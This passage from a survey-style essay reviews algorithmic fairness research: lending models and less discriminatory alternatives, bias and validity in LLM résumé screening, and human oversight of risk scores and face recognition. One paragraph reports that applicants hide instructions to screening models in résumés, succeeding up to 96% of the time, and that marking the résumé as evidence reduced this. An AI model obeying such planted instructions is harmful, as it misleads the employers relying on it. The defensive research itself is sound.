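Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of each group who would repay (*r*₁ is the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers who would and would not repay. For the 800 white and 200 Black borrowers in the reweighting example, with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − (800 / 880) × 0.10, or about 0.91. One person interviewed by Black and colleagues gave 0.5 as an example of a credit model's score on a closely related measure. A lender with such a model can't claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable.

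But a rule can exist without anyone being able to find it, because a lender doesn't know in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also show that, even with full information, finding the fairest rule can be computationally infeasible, although finding a close approximation is feasible. The bigger problem is telling a real improvement from a lucky one. Given past records, anyone can write a rule that approves exactly the borrowers who repaid, but its perfect record won't make it useful for the next applicant. A court therefore can't judge a proposed alternative only by how it performs on data its author has already seen.

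Laufer and colleagues tested how well reductions in disparity hold up on new data. They drew up to 100 retrained models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured it again on another. The reductions held up on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by 0.6 to 1.7 points for the others. Usefulness rose for some models and fell for others.

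On the German Credit dataset, which is much smaller and had only a small gap to begin with, no reduction was statistically significant. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the new data in at most 1.8% of trials, compared with 1% for a model picked at random from the 100. The smallest of 100 measured gaps is small partly by chance, and with little data it may be almost entirely by chance. Lenders should therefore keep back some data for a final check. For the same reason, a lender may reject, in good faith, a model that later turns out to be fairer.

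Lenders also complain that a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues offer a rule for stopping, which in its simplest form is to stop when

*p* × *G* < *c* / *b*.

Here *p* is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far, *G* is the gap that remains, *c* is the cost of training another model, and *b* is what the lender would pay to reduce the gap by one point. If the best gap is 8 points and *p* is 1%, one more model should reduce the gap by at most 0.08 points on average. If training a model costs $40 and the lender would pay $400 a point, *c* / *b* is 0.1. Since 0.08 is less than 0.1, the lender can stop and show a court why. In the experiments, following the rule usually meant training tens of models more than necessary, which adds little expense when each costs a fraction of a cent. The rule applies only to repeated runs of one fixed training process,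 so a lender that stops retraining might still do better with different inputs.

A regulator has the reverse problem of deciding from limited data whether an alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this. An alternative counts only if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of these. Model 2 would have failed this requirement on Upstart's measure if its extra error was real, so the test doesn't determine how much accuracy a lender should give up.

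### Better predictions can widen gaps

Machine learning can help some applicants whom older credit scores misjudge, as lenders often say, but a more accurate model also identifies people who are riskier than they looked. Suppose an old model gives two borrowers a 6% risk of default, and a new one correctly separates them into 3% and 9%. The first is then offered a lower interest rate and the second a higher one. If Black borrowers are more likely than others to be moved to 9%, the new model widens the racial gap in interest rates even though it is more accurate.

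In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) found in US mortgage data that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain when machine learning replaced traditional credit models. In their simulation of the market, differences in interest rates grew both between and within groups. This may be because a flexible model picks up proxies for race, or because it finds real patterns that older models missed. Their summary for VoxEU adds that machine learning also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. A lender would therefore have needed to check both approvals and interest rates to see both the improvement and the harm.

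Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) warn that narrowing the approval gap may make lenders' decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers noisier and less accurate. They suggest that regulators weigh equal outcomes and equal accuracy together. Relman Colfax had a similar rule against alternatives that predict much less accurately for one group, but never checked whether Model 2 met it, so the case for Model 2 is incomplete.

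### Language models as underwriters

Some lenders are adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to their mortgage systems. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open-source models on real mortgage applications, each in two versions with identical finances. One version placed the applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood and the other in a minority one. Three of the four models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

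Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help, and in some conditions it made the gap larger. It also increased the disparity in refusals that the model attributed to "Other", a reason an applicant can hardly contest. The models' reasons often didn't match those real lenders had given, so the models weren't just copying established underwriting practice.

The four models have seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and are far less capable than the best current systems, which may behave differently. The experiment also tested the models alone, without the fixed rules and staff a lender would use alongside them. But the experiment is good evidence against relying on an instruction in the prompt as a safeguard. A lender can instead remove the neighbourhood from the application before giving it to the model, or use the language model only to extract figures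 from documents and leave the decision to a scoring model that the lender can retrain and test.

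## Screening job applicants with language models

An employer that screens applicants with a language model usually pays for access to a general model such as GPT or Claude and has no model of its own to retrain. It sends the model a job advert and a résumé and asks whether the applicant should go through to the next stage. The scoring rule is a prompt, a few sentences of instructions that a recruiter can write in an afternoon. The employer doesn't know which texts the model learned from, and nobody trained the model to predict a target such as job performance. The supplier can also update the model even if the prompt stays the same. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final judgements on 39% of résumés, so a new model can change the result for many applicants.

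Most research on these systems is about whether they discriminate by race or gender, as plaintiffs allege in a class action against the software company Workday. Researchers usually test for this with a method taken from studies of human recruiters.

### The human benchmark

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to race, gender or another trait, usually the name, and count the replies. Any systematic gap in replies must therefore come from how employers react to the cue. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that applications with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names in Boston and Chicago.

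Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger experiment in 2022, in which they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026). Adjusting for employer and occupation reduces the gap to 1.6 points.

### Fourteen models and one prompt

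Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models as recruiters. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The adverts were sampled to match the companies in the 2022 experiment. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

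Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. The gap is (*b* − *c*) / 24,024. To check whether it could be chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which calculates

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If neither group had an advantage, the test result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was 2.12 points and the test result was 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, *b* was 871 and *c* was 904, and the test result was 0.6. The gender test worked the same way, with 48,048 pairs.

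In the table below, positive gaps favour White or male names, negative gaps favour Black or female names, and "n.s." marks gaps that are not statistically significant:

| Model | Answered yes (race test) | Race gap, points | Pairs with different answers (race test) | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | 7.4% | +0.11 (n.s.) |
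| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
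| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White and male names. Its race gap was small relative to its approval rate of 91%, but it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, approving men at about 79% of the rate for women, just below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use.

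Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but their trend is weak evidence because it starts from a single 2023 model. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, does not fit, since it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

An average gap near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-5.4-mini treated the two candidates in a pair differently more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences cancelled out. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test, and nearly half of those were paired with an otherwise identical candidate whom it rejected. Some of this may be random variation rather than a response to names. The same model, with the same prompt, approved 45% of candidates in the gender test.

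The test also used only a single prompt and one-word answers, with reasoning switched off for the GPT-5 model. The models saw each job's title, employer, location and date, but no list of duties. The results are good evidence that, in a quick yes-or-no screen, most of these models don't reproduce human recruiters' preference for White names. They don't show what happens when an employer asks a model for a score, a summary or a suggested salary.

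### Bias by other routes

Some employers have a model summarise each résumé for a recruiter or another model to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how the applicant's experience fitted the job. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the fourth sentence sometimes differed. For one applicant for a chief executive job, it cited "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another.

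The researchers then had two models score the applicants out of ten and counted how often a change of name moved someone across a pass mark of six:

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models read résumés, average scores differed between racial and gender groups. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of a summary, which gave an opinion, the group differences disappeared but individual decisions became less stable. A group-level bias audit, such as those New York City requires of automated hiring tools, could therefore pass the less stable design. The whole summary worked much better than the fourth sentence alone, so the main danger is giving the decision-maker an opinion without the facts.

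The wording of a job advert can also affect a model's ratings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate whose gender or race was stated in the prompt. Women averaged 7.53 out of ten when adverts used words like "collaborative" and 6.72 when they used words like "competitive". The drop for men, from 7.11 to 6.85, was not statistically significant. The two sets of adverts were for different kinds of job, but the pattern held when the researchers hid the job titles.

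For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared adverts for the same jobs that either welcomed underrepresented candidates or asked for "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates' average score fell from 8.45 with the first wording to 6.25 with the second, and White candidates' fell from 7.16 to 6.16. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-White candidates, but Black candidates still scored slightly higher than White ones. The exclusionary wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given Black candidates.

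The stated race accounted for much of the difference. In a related test, the models played job seekers and rated their interest in each job. The "cultural fit" wording lowered the rating by 0.73 points when the prompt gave no race and by 1.60 points when it described the job seeker as Black.

Salary estimates favor men, the reverse of Gao's gender results. Keita and colleagues gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men. The versions also differed in wording, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found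 a similar split in older models, which were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay.

These findings can all be true because the experiments change different cues and measure different outputs. Suppose a name lowers every applicant's score by one point out of 100 and the pass mark is 60. Only the few applicants who would otherwise have scored between 60 and 61 will fail because of it, so a test of yes-or-no decisions will show little effect, while a test of average scores will show the full point. Names are also weaker cues than a stated race, and stating race may trigger any training the model has had against discrimination. An employer therefore can't rely on a published result unless its model, prompt and type of output are close to those in the experiment.

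### Picking the better candidate

A screener that chose at random would pass a name-swap test on average but would be useless for hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models choose the better applicant. For each of 186 job adverts, they generated a résumé that met the requirements, then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications. Given two résumés, the models could pick either one or decline to choose.

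Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 87% to 93% of pairs when the versions differed by one qualification, and in 99% when they differed by three. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% to 59% and 86% to 97% of pairs, respectively. For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose. Refusals take up recruiters' time but are less harmful than wrong choices, which can lose a good applicant the job. Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the largest race gap in Gao's test, chose the weaker résumé in about two-thirds of its errors.

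When the researchers used real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Even that test was easier than real hiring, where one applicant may have more experience and another better skills. It also doesn't show that the chosen applicant would do the job well, which is what an employer most needs to know.

The answer format also affects how well a model's judgments reflect an applicant's qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with 20 runs for each résumé. Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than grades out of five, and yes-or-no answers did worst. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the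 applicant every time when asked for a yes or no.

In head-to-head comparisons, all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An employer can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders and sending any pair with conflicting results to a recruiter.

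### Unstable decisions and AI-written applications

A model that can identify the stronger applicant may still react to irrelevant details in a résumé. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés presented the same qualifications and found that models better at identifying the stronger applicant did not necessarily make more stable decisions.

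Roy and colleagues found no overall bias against Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes. But GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé with two qualifications missing a score of 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Both versions scored 85 when the qualifications were restored. The researchers chose this case afterwards, and other cases favoured the protected group, so it is evidence of unstable scoring, not of caste bias.

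Much of this instability has little to do with names. When Nghiem and colleagues ran the same résumé twice under the same name, the wording of the fourth sentence sometimes changed sharply. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name produced an unusually large change, the wording also changed that much when the name stayed the same.

Models may also prefer résumés written with certain AI tools. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that experiment preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist.

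The effect is smaller when everyone uses AI. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine models score the applications. In the worst case, the stronger half of the candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates then lost their places, on top of the roughly two who would have lost them if everyone had used the same tool.

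Most of the preference came from measurable features of the writing, above all how closely a letter matched the wording of the advert. When the scoring model was also given the candidate's CV, the favourite writer's advantage fell from 0.45 points out of ten to 0.12. An employer can therefore limit the problem by always scoring a cover letter together with the CV.

Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants who can't afford a subscription are at a disadvantage, because both free models they tested, which run on a laptop, did badly. This disadvantage is less certain than the preference itself, since many better chatbots also have free versions.

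### What the fixes achieve

Removing names from résumés is easy and prevents a model from reacting to them, but other parts of a résumé carry similar information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, created 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, most with added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering typical of a particular ethnic group and gender. Models could identify both traits almost perfectly. When 18 models compared these résumés with versions that lacked the additions, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually did best, and Indian candidates did worst.

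The details added to the résumés were deliberately stereotypical, such as volunteering at a mosque, so real résumés may produce smaller gaps. Some, such as membership of a robotics club, could also be relevant to a job. The experiment still suggests that employers can easily improve screening by deleting names, along with any languages and hobbies the job doesn't require. When the researchers removed languages, one model's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

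Telling a model to be fair is much less reliable. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold diversity and evaluate everyone without bias, and separately asked them to give reasons. Neither consistently reduced gender gaps, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Tan and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from asking for reasons, and the average gap between groups rose slightly. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

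Structured criteria are more promising, but only with a model that can apply them. Roy and colleagues had four models check résumés for evidence of specific qualifications. All four reliably detected when a résumé gained a preferred qualification, but when a required one was missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected it 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. An employer could have a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro quote the evidence for each requirement, apply a fixed rule to the results, and leave out the general verdict that was so unstable in summaries. Recruiters often copy a model's overall recommendation, but they can check a quotation against the résumé in seconds.

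Structure also helps against applicants who hide instructions to the model in their résumés. Without protection, these instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Roy and colleagues reduced this to below 6% by marking the résumé as evidence, separate from the employer's rules, although the benefit varied between models.

Keeping a fixed version of the model prevents an update from changing the screening rule unnoticed. With Gao's prompt, for example, moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have cut the share of candidates who got a yes from 91% to 48%, and moving on to GPT-5.4-mini would have raised it to 78%. Cutoff scores also don't transfer between models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100.

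Keeping a fixed version of a model also preserves its faults. An employer that had kept GPT-3.5-turbo would have kept the model's preference for White and male names. Suppliers also eventually withdraw old versions. The employer therefore needs a set of test résumés, including matched names and known differences in qualifications, to run before every change of model or prompt.

Running each real application twice with the same name would catch many of the remaining unstable cases. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would flag about three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to names, without the employer needing to know anyone's race or gender. The second run doubles the cost of using the model, and a recruiter still has to read the flagged applications.

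## Keeping a human decision-maker

Several of the safeguards for résumé screening end with a recruiter reading the doubtful cases. Courts and police forces rely on people even more. A judge can ignore a risk score, and a detective is supposed to check a face-recognition match before arresting anyone. Developers and the organizations that use their systems often cite this final human decision as the main reason the systems are safe.

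Whether keeping a human decision-maker makes these tools safe depends on three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: does the tool predict the outcome, does it predict better than people do, and do people decide better when they have it? A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. For example, a score can predict better than judges on average and still not improve their decisions, because they disregard it or follow it in the wrong cases.

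Pretrial scores predict somewhat better than chance. The case that software can beat judges rests mostly on the New York bail data, where judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of their error was inconsistency. Testing whether judges decide better with a score requires an experiment in real courtrooms.

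### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first such experiment on a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A formula that reflects local policy then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

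The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed defendants for two years. The final results appear in a summary by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. The effect on defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime gives an idea of the size:

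| Decision | With the printout | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seemed to do little. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, so even a perfect score could have improved few outcomes. A third possibility is that officials who saw the printout in half their cases learned how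 the PSA scored defendants and applied this to the other half, which would make the measured effect too small.

A county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results.

### Could the score have done better alone?

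*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the county would have done better to let the score decide instead of the judges, using interim data from 1,891 first arrests. The selective labels problem again makes this hard to measure, because nobody learns what a defendant given bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation avoids this problem when judges with the printout are compared with judges without it. The two groups of defendants are alike, so about the same share of each would have no new criminal activity if released on a signature bond. If judges give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be setting needless bail for fewer of them. In the interim data reported by Imai and colleagues, 494 of the 943 defendants whose judges had no printout (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity.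 With the printout, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1%). Needless bail therefore fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so that comparison is less exact. But the score and the judge can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. The outcome is known where the score recommended bail and the judge chose a signature bond. It is unknown where the score recommended a signature bond and the judge set bail, but this happened in only 9% of cases without the printout, so the range of possible answers is fairly narrow.

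The score was harsher than the judges, recommending bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%, with or without the printout. Following the score would have meant more needless bail, especially for non-white defendants, with no clear reduction in missed cases. Whether the judge or the score is preferable depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if one needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed offence. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the score. They also gave the same information to Llama 3, an older language model, which was harsher than the judge too.

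Judges in Dane County did protect defendants from an overly harsh tool, but they would have protected them equally well if the county had never adopted it.

### Utah, and scoring what a decision would change

The same score had the opposite tendency in Utah. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse a trial of 9,855 first-arrest cases in four counties. Judges there worked from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges agreed about 20% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 28% if they could. Overall, the share of defendants released without bail rose from 18% to 24%.

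This is a larger shift than in Dane County, and it didn't clearly reduce safety. Combining the published rearrest rates for each group of cases gives about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But judges still set bail in most of the cases where the PSA advised against it.

*Triage Score* also argues that courts have been predicting the wrong thing. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. A judge needs to know what bail would change. There are four kinds of defendant:

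| | No rearrest with bail | Rearrest with bail |
|---|---|---|
| No rearrest if released | Safe | Backlash |
| Rearrest if released | Preventable | Hopeless |

Bail helps only with the "preventable" group. It has no benefit for the "safe" and "hopeless" groups, and it makes things worse for the "backlash" group, for example if someone loses a job while in jail and then steals.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released. Bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's at 30%. A risk score treats them identically. Let *p*₀ be the risk without bail, *p*₁ the risk with it, and *c* the harm bail does as a fraction of the harm of a crime. In the simplest version of the proposal, a court sets bail only if

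*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c*.

If *c* is 0.1, the first defendant gets bail because 0.2 is more than 0.1, and the second doesn't. A court can also add a penalty for regret, so that detaining someone who would have been harmless counts as worse than the direct harm of detention.

The idea fits the Dane County result well. If bail changes the behaviour of one defendant in 20, a tool that finds that defendant is far more useful than one that ranks all 20 by risk. It is also much harder to build, because each defendant is either bailed or released, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Imai and colleagues have to assume that they saw everything that influenced the judges. That is plausible in Utah, where they obtained the files the judges read, but it would be much less plausible if the judges had decided after a live hearing. They haven't yet built a triage score for any court.

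### When a score becomes law

Some states have written risk scores into law to try to make judges take them more seriously. Kentucky has used pretrial scores since 1976. In 2011 it required judges to consider them and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk, though judges could still overrule the default.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reports an early rise of 13 points in the share of people released without having to post bail. That share can rise more than the overall release rate, because many people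 who no longer had to post bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

The law had combined a prediction with a recommendation, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates their effects. Kentucky's scores ran from 0 to 24. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. After June 2011, judges received a recommendation of release without cash bail for defendants with 13 points, but not for almost identical defendants with 14. Albright compares such cases before and after the change, allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores, and finds that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common near the cut-off.

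Judges already had the prediction in these cases, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright attributes its effect to reduced liability, because whoever wrote the recommendation shares the blame if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime. In support of this, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see they were low-risk. For a designer, the wording on the printout is therefore a safety decision, separate from the accuracy of the score.

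Virginia tried something similar at sentencing. It asked for a tool to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. It adopted the tool statewide in 2002, and the share of eligible offenders diverted went from 34% to 33%. Some judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and others nearly 70%, so an offender's sentence still depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

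Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this to incentives. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they seldom notice a harmless person in jail. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. Both places changed other policies at the same time, so these results can't be attributed to the score alone.

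### Who benefits from overrides

Letting judges overrule a score helps if they do it in the cases the score gets wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random.

A minority of judges did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. The research covered only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. The findings suggest that overrides help when the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks.

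Overrides can also bring back the bias a score was supposed to remove. In later work on Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures from the recommendation, while Black offenders received longer sentences. The tool's influence also declined over time. Leniency towards young or employed offenders may reflect a defensible value that the score leaves out, but extra severity towards Black offenders is not defensible. A court can't detect that severity unless it records its overrides by race.

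### Recruiters who copy the machine

Judges mostly err by ignoring the software, but in hiring there is evidence that people follow it too closely. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Their 2025 paper, *No Thoughts Just AI*, reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, participants did too, whichever race it was. They followed a severely biased AI's preferences about 90% of the time.

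The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so real recruiters may be more careful. But care alone won't solve the problem, because the candidates from different races were equally qualified and accepting the AI's choice was reasonable in any single case. The bias appears only when someone counts a few hundred decisions, which a person reviewing one application at a time is badly placed to do.

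Some changes to the process can help people make better decisions. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations made decisions that were 13% less biased. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with AI support. When the AI was wrong, people who had given their own verdict before seeing its answer were more accurate. When the AI was right, seeing its answer first gave no reliable advantage in the larger experiment. An employer could therefore have recruiters record a rating before they see the software's. This takes longer and offsets some of the software's savings.

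### When a match is only a lead

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software returns the faces that look most similar, whether or not the culprit is among them. If it wrongly matches one photograph in 100,000, a search of ten million will produce about 100 innocent lookalikes. Police policies therefore commonly require officers to treat a match as only a lead and to have other evidence before they arrest anyone.

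The rule was in place when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. A thief had stolen watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018, and the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's video through their facial recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. The state police wrote in capital letters in their report to Detroit that the match was not a positive identification and not probable cause for arrest.

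Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the same video, and she picked Williams. Officers arrested him on that basis in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up wasn't independent evidence, although people had nominally checked the match twice. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing him with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. People are also poor at catching this kind of error. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that in a series of earlier face-matching experiments, people helped by AI never became more accurate than the AI alone.

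Williams's case is one of several. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified this way without independent evidence. Both are minimum figures, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software.

More cases have followed. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman, after a face-recognition match and a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data indicated that he had been miles away. In March 2026 news organisations reported that Angela Lipps of Tennessee had spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota after a face-recognition match. Bank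 records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. In both cases a few hours of checking before the arrest could have cleared the suspect.

A more specific rule would have blocked the arrest of Robert Williams. Under a 2024 settlement with him, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They must first have some other reason to suspect the person. The old warning had left each detective to decide what counted as enough evidence.

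### Green's criticism, and what a reply needs

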